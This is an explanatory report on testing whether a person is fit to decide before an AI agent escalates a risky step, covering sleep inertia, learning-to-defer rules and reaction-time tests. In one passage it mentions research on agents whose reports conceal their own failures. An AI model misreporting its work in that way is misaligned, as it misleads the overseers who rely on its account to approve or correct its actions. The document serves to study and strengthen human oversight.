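# Checking that a person is fit to decide before an AI hands over a decision

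## What has to be true of the person who receives an escalation

An AI agent is a program that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. Developers often build agents to stop before a risky step and pass the decision to a person, which is called escalation. The person who receives the decision is the escalation target. Escalation protects people only if the target can make the decision well when it arrives. Airlines, trucking companies and other safety-critical employers face the same question about their own staff, known as fitness for duty, and some of them test for it. The equivalent for AI is a readiness check, which is any test, question or monitor used to judge whether a person is ready to decide before an AI system relies on their answer.

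Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. The last step is to delete the old copy, which nobody can undo. The agent has instructions to ask first, so it pages the on-call engineer at 4 a.m. The engineer replies "approve" eight seconds later. The agent deletes the old copy, and the deletion is logged as authorised by a human.

That case is invented, but sleep researchers have measured something similar. In the Fire Code Reform Centre's *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (1997), Danielle Pisani and Dorothy Bruck had twelve volunteers sleep in a laboratory and woke each of them twice with a fire alarm, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep, the stage most associated with dreaming. The volunteers then played three-minute rounds of a computer game, sending a fire truck and a helicopter to save trees and houses. Not counting what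 would have survived with nobody playing, they saved 51% as much in the first three minutes after deep sleep as they did when properly awake, and 65% as much after REM sleep. Performance after deep sleep stayed low for twelve minutes before recovering almost completely, and an eight-second approval falls at the very start of that period.

Twelve healthy people aged 18 to 30 are a small sample on which to base a general rule. *Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023), a review of 70 studies for the EU's aviation regulator, found that this grogginess, known as sleep inertia, lasted between zero and 35 minutes. Nearly all the studies took place in laboratories. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) puts the worst time for waking at about 3 to 5 a.m. for people who normally sleep at night.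 However, *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that waking people at night did not magnify anchoring, the pull of a number or suggestion they have already seen. Grogginess may therefore not make a reader lean more heavily on the recommendation that an agent's page often carries.

### Seven ways to be unready

Sleepiness is only one thing that could have been wrong with the engineer. A ready person is reachable, alert, attending to this request, qualified to judge it, authorised to decide it and informed about the case, and has enough time to think. A person can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other six.

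Reaching the right person can be hard. Gupta and Khanna (2016), in *Getting the (Right) Doctor, Right Away*, describe a radiologist who saw a collapsed lung on an X-ray but could not tell which doctor to page, and had to phone the recovery unit and have a nurse look up the schedule. They also cite a count from two teaching hospitals, where 1,409 of 10,190 pages (14%) went to the wrong clinician over two months. About 15% of those misdirected pages called for immediate action.

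On an Air Canada flight from Toronto to Zurich in January 2011, alertness was almost the only condition the first officer failed to meet. He was qualified and authorised, and according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11F0012*, he had 12,000 hours of flying time and had reported for duty feeling well rested. Over the Atlantic he napped for 75 minutes, although the airline's limit was 40, until a radio call by the captain woke him. About a minute later, the captain pointed out an oncoming aircraft 1,000 feet below them. The first officer initially mistook the planet Venus for it. By the time he saw the aircraft, the captain had told him twice where it was, but he thought it was descending towards them and pushed the control column forward. The dive and recovery injured 14 passengers and two flight attendants.

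A person can also be awake but not paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one permission prompt after another stop looking closely at what they approve. Too little work can have the same effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

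The person must be qualified for the particular decision being escalated. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced software developer who would be listed as an expert on any staff list, but who relies too much on an agent when using it to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. The person also needs the authority to make the decision. The engineer in the 4 a.m. case might understand databases perfectly and have the right to restart servers, but have no right to destroy customer records. That authority must also work in practice. If the stop button does not work or the organisation ignores what the person decides, the person has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options".

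The person deciding needs to be informed, but their account of the case usually comes from the same system that is requesting approval, a problem pilots and doctors face less often. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose reports conceal their own failures, and on experienced developers who assume an agent will follow its plan. The person also needs enough time. Agents produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, so someone with every other qualification may have only ten minutes to read material that takes an hour.

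This list overlaps with an earlier one by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person oversees a system effectively only if they have causal power over it, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Authority belongs under causal power, alertness and attention under self-control, and qualification and information under knowledge. None of this list's seven items covers intentions, so an engineer who is fully capable of judging the deletion, but approves it just to get back to bed sooner, would pass every check on capacity.

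### When an AI system should pass a case on

Computer scientists have worked out when it is better to hand over a decision, in research called learning to defer. A model is trained to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a person's, and if it defers, the person's answer stands. The older approach, usually called a reject option, set a fixed penalty for declining to answer. If declining counts as a tenth of an error, the model answers whenever it is at least 90% confident and otherwise declines, no matter who would receive the decision.

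Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the person into the calculation. If the model keeps a case, the chance of an error is one minus the probability that its best answer is right. If it defers, the chance of an error is one minus the probability that the person is right. To make the fewest errors overall, it should take the smaller of the two each time, which means deferring when

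P(person is right | this case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | this case).

A model that is 85% sure should therefore defer to someone who gets such cases right 94% of the time, but should decide the case itself if that figure is 80%. A person can outperform even the best possible model because they may know things the model has no access to. This simple version counts all errors equally, which suits image labelling better than deleting records. Mozannar and Sontag's general version weights outcomes by how bad they are, so a wrong deletion can count for more than a needless delay.

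On the left-hand side of the rule, the person's chance of being right varies with the case but not with the time of day or how long the person has been awake. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, observe that most work in the field makes this assumption, and Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make the same criticism. Mou and colleagues replace the person's chance of being right with the chance at time *t* and leave the rest of the rule unchanged, but the chance at time *t* is hard to estimate.

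The fixed version can make decisions less accurate. Suppose the engineer is right 94% of the time when awake and 60% of the time just after waking, and one escalation in twenty wakes the engineer up. The average is then about 92%. A model that is right 85% of the time and uses only this average will defer on every case. When it wakes the engineer at 4 a.m., the chance of a right answer falls from 85% to 60%.

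### How much a person's accuracy moves

Skilled professionals' accuracy at their own task can vary with the time of day. *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) analysed mammogram readings by 197 radiologists and measured specificity, the share of cancer-free images correctly passed as normal. Specificity was 82.74% between 8 and 10 a.m., 71.70% between 10 a.m. and noon, 81.39% in the mid-afternoon and 73.95% after 4 p.m. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020), each radiologist read a set of 60 images, 40 of them normal, so the late-morning drop amounts to four or five more false alarms per set. The radiologists' ability to find real cancers did not change significantly.

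The readings took place in two-hour blocks at conference workshops, not over a working day, and Alshabibi's team did not attribute the result to fatigue. They suspected instead that readers became more cautious in the late morning and called an image suspicious on less evidence. Each radiologist also appears to have done only one reading, in which case the study compared different people at different hours. The analysis adjusted for experience and fellowship training, but the groups could still differ in other ways.

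In routine screening, by contrast, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2020) found only small differences by time of day. Their paper, *Time of day and mammographic reader performance*, examined 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers caught, declined gradually through the day while specificity rose. For broken bones, *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* reports no statistically significant effect of time of day. Time of day is evidently a poor indicator of a person's state.

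Better evidence that an individual's performance changes comes from a much simpler task. Mou and colleagues looked at people who had labelled small photographs of things like cats and trucks for a public dataset. They found nine whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Because these nine were picked out for their decline, we can't infer from them how common such declines are. But all nine had passed the dataset's official attention checks, so such checks can miss a large drop in accuracy.

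Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI gradually erodes the skills that oversight requires. Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation or from early studies. If they are right, a record of someone's accuracy from before they started using the agent will overstate their accuracy a year later.

### How to score a readiness check

The measures of how well a radiologist sorts images also apply to how well a readiness check sorts people. They all depend on a reference standard, an independent measure of who was actually impaired. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 people who take a check.

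| | Impaired, by the reference standard | Fit, by the reference standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the check | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed by the check | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of impaired people whom the check flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of fit people whom it passes, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The base rate is the share of everyone tested who is impaired, here 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are impaired, and it is lower than most people would guess from the other figures. Here it is 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half of the people this check flags are fit to decide.

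For mammograms the reference standard is fairly clear, since the organisers of a test set know which images show cancer. For readiness someone has to choose a standard, and the choice matters. The volunteers in the Fire Code Reform Centre experiment also rated their own sleepiness, which is about the easiest readiness check to run. If the firefighting score is the reference standard, the ratings did not match it well. Volunteers felt sleepy for longer after REM sleep than after deep sleep, but their scores stayed low for twelve minutes after deep sleep and were low only on and off after REM sleep. Fischer and colleagues also found across their review that how alert people said they felt did not clearly track how well they performed.

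### When to check

Employers can check a person's fitness before a shift, when a decision is needed, or continuously while the person works. The Air Canada flight shows the weakness of checking only at the start of a shift. The first officer signed on at 7.35 p.m., probably near the daily peak of his alertness, and would very likely have passed any reasonable test, but the dive came more than six hours later. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada says pilots may struggle to judge in the early evening whether they will be fit for a whole night flight.

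A check at the moment of decision would have shown that he wasn't fit to decide, though it would have caused a delay. The airline's own procedure said that a pilot should have at least 15 minutes without duties after a nap, except in emergencies. Kovac and colleagues suggest waiting 30 minutes after waking to make decisions that are not urgent. They acknowledge that emergencies often cannot wait, and for those they propose staggering naps so that somebody is always awake. An AI agent that is about to delete a database can usually wait half an hour, but one that is trying to stop a cyberattack probably cannot.

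Continuous checking means watching for signs such as slow replies while the person is on duty. The Board also lists this among the standard defences against fatigue. It suits someone who sits at a console all night but is little help with an engineer asleep at home, because there is nothing to watch until the page arrives.

Some conditions can be checked earlier than others. Qualifications and permissions change slowly, and an employer can confirm most of them before the shift begins. Alertness and attention can change within minutes. The agent has to raise the case before anyone can check whether the person has understood it and has enough time to consider it.

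## Choosing a measure: lapse tests and their alternatives

Researchers have more practice measuring alertness than any of the other six conditions a ready person has to meet. Their most common tool is the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), in which a person spends several minutes pressing a button each time a signal appears. The test requires no expertise, so an employer can give the same one to a pilot, a security guard or an on-call engineer.

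### How the test works

*Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss* (Basner and Dinges, 2011) sets out rules for the standard ten-minute form of the test. The person watches an empty red box on a screen. After a random wait of two to ten seconds, a counter appears in the box and starts counting milliseconds. The person presses a button as quickly as possible to stop the counter, and the reaction time stays on the screen for a second before another random wait begins. Because the waits vary, nobody can do well by tapping in rhythm.

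A ten-minute test produces about 90 reaction times. A response that takes 500 milliseconds (ms) or longer counts as a lapse. A press before the signal appears, or within 100 ms of it, is too early to be a real reaction and counts as a false start. If the person has not pressed after 30 seconds, the computer sounds an alarm and records a 30-second lapse.

People improve very little on the psychomotor vigilance test with repetition. *Psychomotor Vigilance Performance*, by Dorrian, Rogers and Dinges, reports that people learn it in one to three tries, compared with 30 to 60 for a common test of matching symbols to digits. It also reports that among nine people who spent eight hours in bed each night and took the test on six days, stable differences between people accounted for about 89% of the variation in daily lapse counts. Some well-rested people lapse more than others, so a person's own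 rested score is a better baseline than other people's average.

### Why tired people become erratic

Lack of sleep makes reactions unpredictable as well as slow. Dorrian and colleagues show results from one volunteer who stayed awake for 88 hours. After 12 hours awake, the volunteer's responses were consistently quick, with no false starts. After 36 hours, the volunteer had occasional lapses and made seven false starts. By 84 hours, lapses were frequent and some responses took more than eight seconds.

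In the 1950s, researchers at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research explained this pattern as brief episodes of sleep that interrupt otherwise normal performance. This explanation is incomplete, because sleep loss also slows a person's fastest responses and causes false starts. Dorrian and colleagues propose that the drive to fall asleep and the effort to stay awake operate at the same time, so performance at any moment depends on which is stronger. On this view, false starts are a side effect of fighting sleep, so urging a tired person to concentrate may replace some lapses with false starts.

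Very long lapses are probably sleep. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* counted any response slower than three seconds as a "behavioural microsleep", because the person's eyes are closed about 95% of the time when a response is that slow. Responses faster than half a second nearly always happen with the eyes open, although sleep loss slows these too.

A tired person can also perform well for a short time. In the 1920s and 1930s, the sleep researcher Nathaniel Kleitman and a few associates stayed awake for 60 to 114 hours and found that they could often still match their rested performance briefly. When Kleitman extended a colour-naming task from one minute to twelve, slowing and errors appeared. This is why the PVT lasts for minutes. A prompt such as "tap here to confirm you are awake" would show little more than that somebody was there to respond.

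However, an employer who often gives tired people long tests may make them more tired. In an experiment that Dorrian and colleagues describe, people stayed awake for 40 hours and took either a ten-minute or a twenty-minute test every two hours. After about 22 hours, people taking the longer test did worse in its first ten minutes than people taking the ten-minute test.

### Which score to use

The same 90 reaction times can produce many different scores. Basner and Dinges compared ten of them, using 31 people who had stayed awake for 33 hours and 43 people who had spent only four hours in bed for five nights running. For each score they calculated an effect size:

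effect size = average change within a person ÷ standard deviation of those changes

The effect size is large when sleep loss changes nearly everyone's score by a similar amount, and small when the change is slight or varies a lot between people. The table gives six of the ten scores.

| Score | 33 hours awake | Five nights of four hours in bed |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses plus false starts | 1.94 | 0.90 |
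| Mean response speed | 1.93 | 1.21 |
| Lapses | 1.86 | 0.91 |
| False starts | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Mean reaction time | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Median reaction time | 0.38 | 0.96 |

The measures based on lapses and those that average response speed had effect sizes of 1.59 to 1.94 after the night without sleep and 0.88 to 1.21 after the short nights. Mean reaction time had much smaller effect sizes, although about 40% of the 141 papers that Basner and Dinges surveyed had reported it.

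Mean reaction time is a poor measure because one very long lapse can outweigh all the other responses. If a person gives nine responses of 250 ms and one of 5,000 ms, the mean is 725 ms, almost three times the usual figure. Mean response speed is less affected. Speed is 1,000 divided by the reaction time in milliseconds, so the nine quick responses each score 4.0 and the slow one scores 0.2, which lowers the mean only from 4.0 to 3.62.

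Something like this happened in the 33-hour experiment, where two people's mean reaction times rose by more than two seconds, while the average rise among the other 29 was about a quarter of a second. Those two made the changes vary so much between people that the effect size shrank. Basner and Dinges declined to call them outliers because they were probably just very vulnerable to sleep loss. They are also the people an employer would most want to identify.

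Speed has the opposite weakness. If every response slows from 250 to 300 ms, mean speed drops to 3.33, a bigger fall than the five-second lapse caused. For a driver, the lapse would be worse. Basner and Dinges recommend using both speed and the number of lapses, which covers both cases.

Even the best of these effect sizes overstate how well the test would work as a readiness check. Each compares averages over several tests, but an engineer who has just been paged would take only one. The volunteers were healthy, aged 22 to 45 and without caffeine. Most on-call staff who are short of sleep will have had one bad night rather than 33 hours awake. After one night with four hours in bed, the effect size was 0.59 for speed and 0.37 for lapses. If the changes follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.59 means about 72% of people were slower than when rested, compared with 50% by chance alone.

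The test detects moderate sleep loss in groups outside the laboratory. *Neural indicators of sleep loss and sleep propensity in male military trainees* reports that lapses and median reaction times worsened when the trainees' sleep fell from 7.4 to 5.4 hours a night, but false starts did not change significantly.

### The three-minute version

A ten-minute test is a long delay before a decision. Basner, Mollicone and Dinges developed a three-minute version and gave it to the same 74 people (*Validity and Sensitivity of a Brief Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT-B)*, 2011). They also shortened the random waits to between one and four seconds, so the test still collected about 62 responses, compared with 94 in the long version. They expected the faster pace to bring out sleepiness sooner.

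People responded faster on the short test, and lapses of 500 ms or more made up 5.3% of responses, compared with 9.6% on the ten-minute test. Basner and colleagues therefore lowered the short test's lapse limit to 355 ms, which made lapses about as frequent as on the ten-minute test. With that limit, the effect size for lapses was 1.49 after 33 hours awake and 0.76 after the five short nights. The effect sizes for the ten-minute test were 1.86 and 0.91.

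Averaged over the measures compared, effect sizes were 22.7% smaller on the short test, which the researchers thought acceptable for a test that takes seven minutes less. The reduction was much larger for the fastest tenth of responses, whose effect size after the short nights was 67.8% smaller. Basner and colleagues suggest that tired people can make enough extra effort to keep their best responses quick for three minutes, but not for ten.

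A fixed-length test can't get much shorter. Earlier researchers judged 90-second and two-minute versions too insensitive, though adaptive versions can stop early once the result is clear. A short test is at least practical for someone who has just woken up. In *Diagnostic Value of Psychomotor Vigilance Task for Severe Sleep Inertia*, researchers woke patients at 7 a.m., gave them a five-minute test while they sat on the bed, and compared their lapses with those from the evening before.

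### Timing on phones and in browsers

An on-call engineer would probably take the test on a phone or in a web browser, and ordinary devices time responses poorly. Khitrov, Laxminarayan and colleagues (2013), in *PC-PVT*, warn that general-purpose computers are not designed for millisecond accuracy, and that software that ignores their delays can report reaction times far from the true ones. According to *Effects of constant and incremental modes of music volume and odor concentration*, consumer keyboards alone add an average delay of about 11 ms to more than 70 ms, depending on the model and how it connects.

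Those delays are large compared with the effects of sleep loss. Basner and Dinges report that one night of four hours in bed lowered mean speed by 0.125 responses per second. For someone whose rested reaction time is 250 ms, that is a slowdown of about 8 ms. Staying awake for 33 hours lowered speed by 0.659 responses per second, or about 49 ms for the same person. Swapping a fast keyboard for a slow one could therefore change the score by more than a night without sleep would.

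Delays matter even more when the test has a fixed lapse limit. With a limit of 355 ms, a true reaction time of 300 ms stays under the limit on the fastest keyboard, which records it as 311 ms, but counts as a lapse on a keyboard that adds 70 ms and records it as 370 ms. Basner and colleagues chose this limit after looking at data from one handheld device, and they caution that it may depend on the hardware. In *A Participatory Artificial Intelligence Driven Shift‐Scheduling Application for Improving Sleep*, care workers took the three-minute test on smartphones after their shifts, with the same 355 ms limit.

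A constant delay cancels out if a person always uses the same device and the employer compares them only with their own earlier scores. Some error remains if the delay varies from press to press or the person switches from a laptop to a phone. Researchers can measure the delay directly. *Effects of total sleep deprivation on performance in a manual spacecraft docking task* describes a check in which a light sensor triggered button presses automatically. The equipment added 9 ms, with a variation of less than 1 ms. Developers of a phone or browser test would need similar figures for each type of device they allow.

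*AuReTim*, which describes a cheap test that uses sounds, notes that results from phones and tablets correlate highly with those from computers. It also notes that people accept such tests well, although some elderly or disabled people have difficulty with them. But a high correlation does not rule out timing errors. A phone that added 60 ms to everyone's reaction time would correlate perfectly with a laboratory device and still fail many rested people.

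### Self-ratings and other short tests

The quickest alternative is to ask the person how alert they feel. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) runs from 1, very alert, to 9, very sleepy. The similar Samn-Perelli scale has seven points, from "fully alert, wide awake" to "completely exhausted". Both take a few seconds and are easy to fake.

Ferguson, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Fatigue in Emergency Services Operations*, compared self-ratings with several performance tests during a simulated wildfire. They had 88 Australian volunteer firefighters work three 12-hour day shifts in protective clothing, dragging tyres, raking debris and handling hoses. Some had eight hours in bed each night, while others had only four on two of the nights, and some worked in temperatures of 33 to 35°C. Between bouts of physical work, the firefighters rated their fatigue and took a set of tests:

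- a five-minute PVT;
- a 60-second tracking test called OSPAT, in which the person keeps a cursor on a target and which several industries use to judge fitness for duty;
- a shape test of about four and a half minutes, in which the person presses a key for three shapes but not for a fourth;
- a test of naming the colour in which a word appears;
- a memory test, in which the person reads a real emergency message for 20 seconds and recalls three details after five minutes.

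From the first session to the most tiring one, the experimental conditions accounted for 60% of the change in Samn-Perelli ratings, 48% of the change in reaction time on the shape test, 41% of the change in PVT speed and 3% of the change on the tracking test. The firefighters' recovery the next day again had a strong effect on the PVT, a weaker one on the shape test's reaction times and almost none on the tracking test. The tracking test may end before a tired person's brief burst of effort does, or the firefighters may not have been tired enough to affect it. The test's scoring formula is a commercial secret, which makes the result harder to explain.

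The self-ratings responded most but predicted performance poorly. The best of them, the Samn-Perelli scale, explained only 11.5% of the variation in PVT speed. People who have slept four hours and worked in the heat know they ought to feel tired, and their ratings may partly reflect that knowledge.

The memory test is the most like reading an agent's request of these measures, and it showed no clear decline between the first session and the most tiring one. People with slow reactions may therefore still understand a short message well. Whether lapses predict performance on the job is a separate question. The comparison also had no independent measure of who was impaired. Ferguson and colleagues took one late session as the point of greatest fatigue, partly because the combined scores on all the measures were worst then.

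### Estimating alertness from schedules

Most employers limit working hours or require rest breaks instead of testing alertness. This takes no time from the job and leaves no test to cheat on. But a person given eight hours off duty may sleep for far fewer, especially if they have a newborn or a long commute.

Sleep-based fatigue models estimate alertness from when a person has slept. They build on two processes that Dorrian and colleagues describe. The pressure to sleep grows with every hour awake, while the body clock raises and lowers alertness over roughly 24 hours. Together these make performance improve during the day, decline overnight and reach its worst point in the early morning. The effects of short nights also add up, which a rule based only on last night's sleep would miss. After two weeks of four or six hours in bed each night, people lapsed as often as those who had gone one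 or two nights without sleep.

The main weakness of such a model is that it describes an average person. Everyone in the 33-hour experiment had been awake equally long, so a model based on sleep times alone would have given all 31 the same estimate, including the two whose reactions slowed by more than two seconds. A model with only these two processes would also leave out sleep inertia, so its estimate for the engineer would be about the same one minute after waking as half an hour later. If the sleep times come from a diary, the engineer can falsify them, which is harder to do with a wristband that records movement.

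### Sensors, and the evidence from air traffic control

An air traffic controller cannot stop watching aircraft for three minutes to take a reaction test. Sensors could in principle track alertness while the person works, as some carmakers already try to do with cameras aimed at the driver's eyes. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, reviewed 34 studies of attention in controllers and people doing similar work. Twenty measured electrical activity in the brain, 17 tracked the eyes and ten recorded the heart, and many combined several signals. *Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection* describes a recent system that combines eye and heart signals to detect fatigue in controllers who watch an airport on screens.

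Aich and colleagues conclude in their review that these methods are still far from ready for a working control room. The largest study had 57 participants. Monitoring systems also have trouble telling a bored controller from an overloaded one. Either may miss a conflict between aircraft, but the bored controller probably needs more to do and the overloaded one less, so an alarm that cannot distinguish them is of limited use.

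The same team tried a cheaper approach in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026). They tested 38 controllers before and after a shift and 13 trainees before and after simulator sessions. They combined two-minute sports watch readings of heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing, blood oxygen and stress into one index. The index moved in the expected direction for 68% of the controllers and in 80% of the trainees' before-and-after comparisons. For a three-minute PVT, the figures were 55% and 33%.

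We can't conclude that the watch measured alertness better because, as Aich and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knew which people had really become less alert. The index fell over a shift, which could mean that people were getting drowsy or just relaxing as the shift ended. The researchers also scored the PVT by mean reaction time, which Basner and Dinges advise against. The trainees averaged 531 ms before their sessions began, slower than the usual cutoff for a lapse, so a few very long responses or a delay in the equipment may have distorted the scores. The watch's stress score followed heart rate almost exactly, so the five signals contained only about three independent pieces of information.

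In *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues (2026) used both a reaction test and a self-rating. Seventeen controllers completed 471 valid sessions of the three-minute reaction test before, during and after their shifts. The test resembles the PVT, but its signals appear at fixed three-second intervals. Even before a shift, the controllers were slower on average than 36 young adults who had been awake for 20 hours, but they rarely missed a signal.

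Drogoul and colleagues infer that the controllers were chronically tired and slowed down to stay accurate. That is plausible, but the controllers were also 42 years old on average, compared with 23 for the comparison group, and took the test on ordinary workstations. Age and equipment could explain part of the gap. An employer who used the younger group's scores as a pass mark might have failed controllers who caught nearly every signal.

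The controllers rated themselves clearly sleepier on evening and night shifts, but their average reaction times did not differ significantly between shift types. As with the firefighters, the ratings responded more strongly than performance did. People in both studies had little reason to hide that they were tired, but an engineer does if a high rating means losing a shift or having to wake a colleague.

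### What each measure covers

Reaction tests are harder to fake than ratings. Someone who presses early to avoid lapses will produce false starts, which the software counts. A person can still cheat by having a colleague take the test, or by responding slowly on purpose when the employer records the rested score, so that a later impaired score looks normal.

The larger problem for an AI agent is that none of these measures tests knowledge or judgement. An engineer could sleep for nine hours, pass the ten-minute PVT without a lapse and still approve the deletion of the wrong database.

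| Measure | Time taken | How to fool it | Reachable? | Alert? | Attending to the request? | Qualified, authorised, informed and with enough time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute PVT | 10 minutes | Send a substitute, or set a slow rested score | Yes | Yes, best after severe sleep loss | No, only to the test | No |
| Three-minute PVT | 3 minutes | Same as above | Yes | Yes, but less sensitive | No, only to the test | No |
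| Shape test | About 5 minutes | Same as above | Yes | Partly | No, only to the test | No |
| Tracking test | 1 minute | Same as above | Yes | Little sign of it in the wildfire simulation | No, only to the test | No |
| Self-rating | Seconds | Choose a better number | Yes | Roughly, if honest | No | No |
| Hours-of-work rules | None | Misreport hours | No | Indirectly | No | No |
| Sleep-based fatigue model | None, or a short diary | Misreport sleep | No | An estimate for an average person | No | No |
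| Watch or heart sensor | None during work | Let someone else wear it | No | Unproven | No | No |
| Eye tracker | None during work | Look at the screen without reading | Only at the workstation | Promising, mostly in simulators | Partly, from where the person looks | No |

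## Showing that the test predicts the decision that matters

An employer who gives staff a reaction test wants to know whether the people who fail it would also make worse decisions. Few studies measure that directly. Some compare a short test with a longer one, and others check that scores get worse after researchers keep people awake or give them alcohol. The most useful studies, and the hardest to run, compare scores with how well the same people do a job. Each kind of study uses a different reference standard, so a figure such as "94% sensitivity" means little until we know which one the researchers used.

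### Agreement with a longer test

Accuracy figures can easily mislead, as they can for adaptive tests, which stop early once the result is clear. *Ultra-short objective alertness assessment* (Basner, 2022) describes an adaptive version of the three-minute psychomotor vigilance test, developed because people often consider even short tests too long. Its reported sensitivity is 93.7% and its specificity is 96.8%.

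Those figures show that the adaptive test usually puts people in the same performance category as the full-length test. They do not show that it catches 93.7% of people who are unfit to work, because the comparison counts it as a success when both tests pass an impaired engineer.

Suppose a full test flags 80 of 100 impaired people and wrongly flags 90 of 900 fit people. Suppose also that an adaptive version reproduces 93.7% of the full test's flags and 96.8% of its passes, and that these rates are the same for impaired and fit people. The adaptive version will flag about 76 of the impaired people and 110 of the fit ones, so its sensitivity to actual impairment is 76% and its specificity is 88%, both well below the published 93.7% and 96.8%.

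Short and long tests do not always agree this well. In *The 3-Minute Psychomotor Vigilance Test Demonstrates Inadequate Convergent Validity*, Antler, Yamazaki and colleagues (2022) gave 83 healthy adults the ten-minute and three-minute tests, one after the other on the same computer, every two hours while they were awake during a 13-day laboratory stay. Everyone had five nights with four hours in bed and one 36-hour period without sleep, separated by four long recovery nights. The researchers checked whether each person's scores on the two tests rose and fell together.

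They calculated 50 such correlations for lapses, covering different days, times of day and stages of the experiment, and took 0.70 as the minimum for adequate agreement. Only two exceeded 0.70, and one of those was so uncertain that its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.28 to 0.91. For response speed, 12 of 50 correlations exceeded 0.70.

The short and long tests agreed least when people were rested. On the baseline day, the correlations for lapses were 0.13 in one half of the volunteers and 0.00 in the other. This is probably partly because a typical rested person had no lapses on the long test and one on the short test, which leaves little variation to correlate. Both tests can correctly show that people are rested and still have a correlation near zero. But Antler and colleagues warn that using rested scores from the short test as a baseline can give misleading results, which is a problem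 for an employer who compares people with their own earlier scores.

The lapse counts also differed. During the sleepless night and the day after it, one group had a median of four lapses on the long test and eight on the short one, and the other group had medians of two and five. People always took the short test second, right after ten minutes on the long one, and the researchers did not measure the delay that the computer added. Either the order or the delay could have raised the count. A pass mark of, say, five lapses would still have been much stricter on the short test.

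Benderoth, Hörmann and colleagues (2021) found better agreement in a study at the German Aerospace Center, *Reliability and validity of a 3-min psychomotor vigilance task*, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.89 between the two tests for response speed. Antler and colleagues point out that most of the correlations for lapses in that study and an earlier one using phones and tablets were below 0.70. An employer who replaces the long test with the short one therefore has better evidence for comparing people's speed than their lapses.

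Researchers also use the psychomotor vigilance test to judge newer measures, so its errors affect those results too. Aich and colleagues call it the "de facto behavioral gold standard" and used it as the benchmark for their sports-watch index, so when the watch and the test gave different results, nobody could tell which was wrong.

### Detecting known sleep loss or alcohol

Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling what happens to people before the test. If they keep someone awake for 36 hours, they know that the person has lost sleep, whatever the test shows.

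In *Validation of AlertMeter® Fatigue Assessment Device for Transportation Workers*, Owen and Sherry (2021) did this with a commercial test in which people spend about two minutes recognising and comparing shapes on a phone or tablet. Seventeen people stayed in a hotel and tried to remain awake for 36 hours, which all but one managed. Every two hours they took the AlertMeter and the psychomotor vigilance test. Predictive Safety, which sells the AlertMeter, helped sponsor the study.

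Owen and Sherry conclude that the AlertMeter showed "strong validity as a measure of fatigue", but their figures are mixed. When they modelled how performance changed over the 36 hours, the AlertMeter and the psychomotor vigilance test correlated at about 0.6. AlertMeter reaction times correlated much more weakly with the number of lapses, at between 0.16 and 0.29 for the four versions of the product. Even at 0.29, one score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other.

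On the tablet version, the share of participants who were slower than at the start also fell as the night went on, from 58% after 16 hours awake to 47% after 22 hours and 24% after 24 hours. On the psychomotor vigilance test, by contrast, 83% were slower after 24 to 26 hours. An employer using the tablet version might therefore have flagged more people around midnight than the next morning, after a night without sleep. Practice is one possible reason, because participants' AlertMeter times improved at first, and that kind of improvement can hide the effect of tiredness.

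The AlertMeter also has an optional memory test. If it worked, it would measure something closer to judgement than reaction speed is. But its scores had average correlations of only 0.19 to 0.25 with standard memory tests, none of them statistically significant.

The German Aerospace Center study was larger and included alcohol. Its 47 volunteers spent 12 days in a sleep laboratory, where each went through several conditions: 38 hours awake, a night with four hours to sleep, drinking, and drinking followed by a night with four hours to sleep. Both the three-minute and the ten-minute test detected the effects of sleep loss and of alcohol, most clearly in response speed.

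An employer has good reason to want a test that responds to both lost sleep and alcohol. The US National Safety Council reports preliminary evidence that alcohol may worsen the impairment from lost sleep. But a poor score does not show the cause, which matters because a tired engineer may be fit to decide after a nap, while one who has been drinking may need hours.

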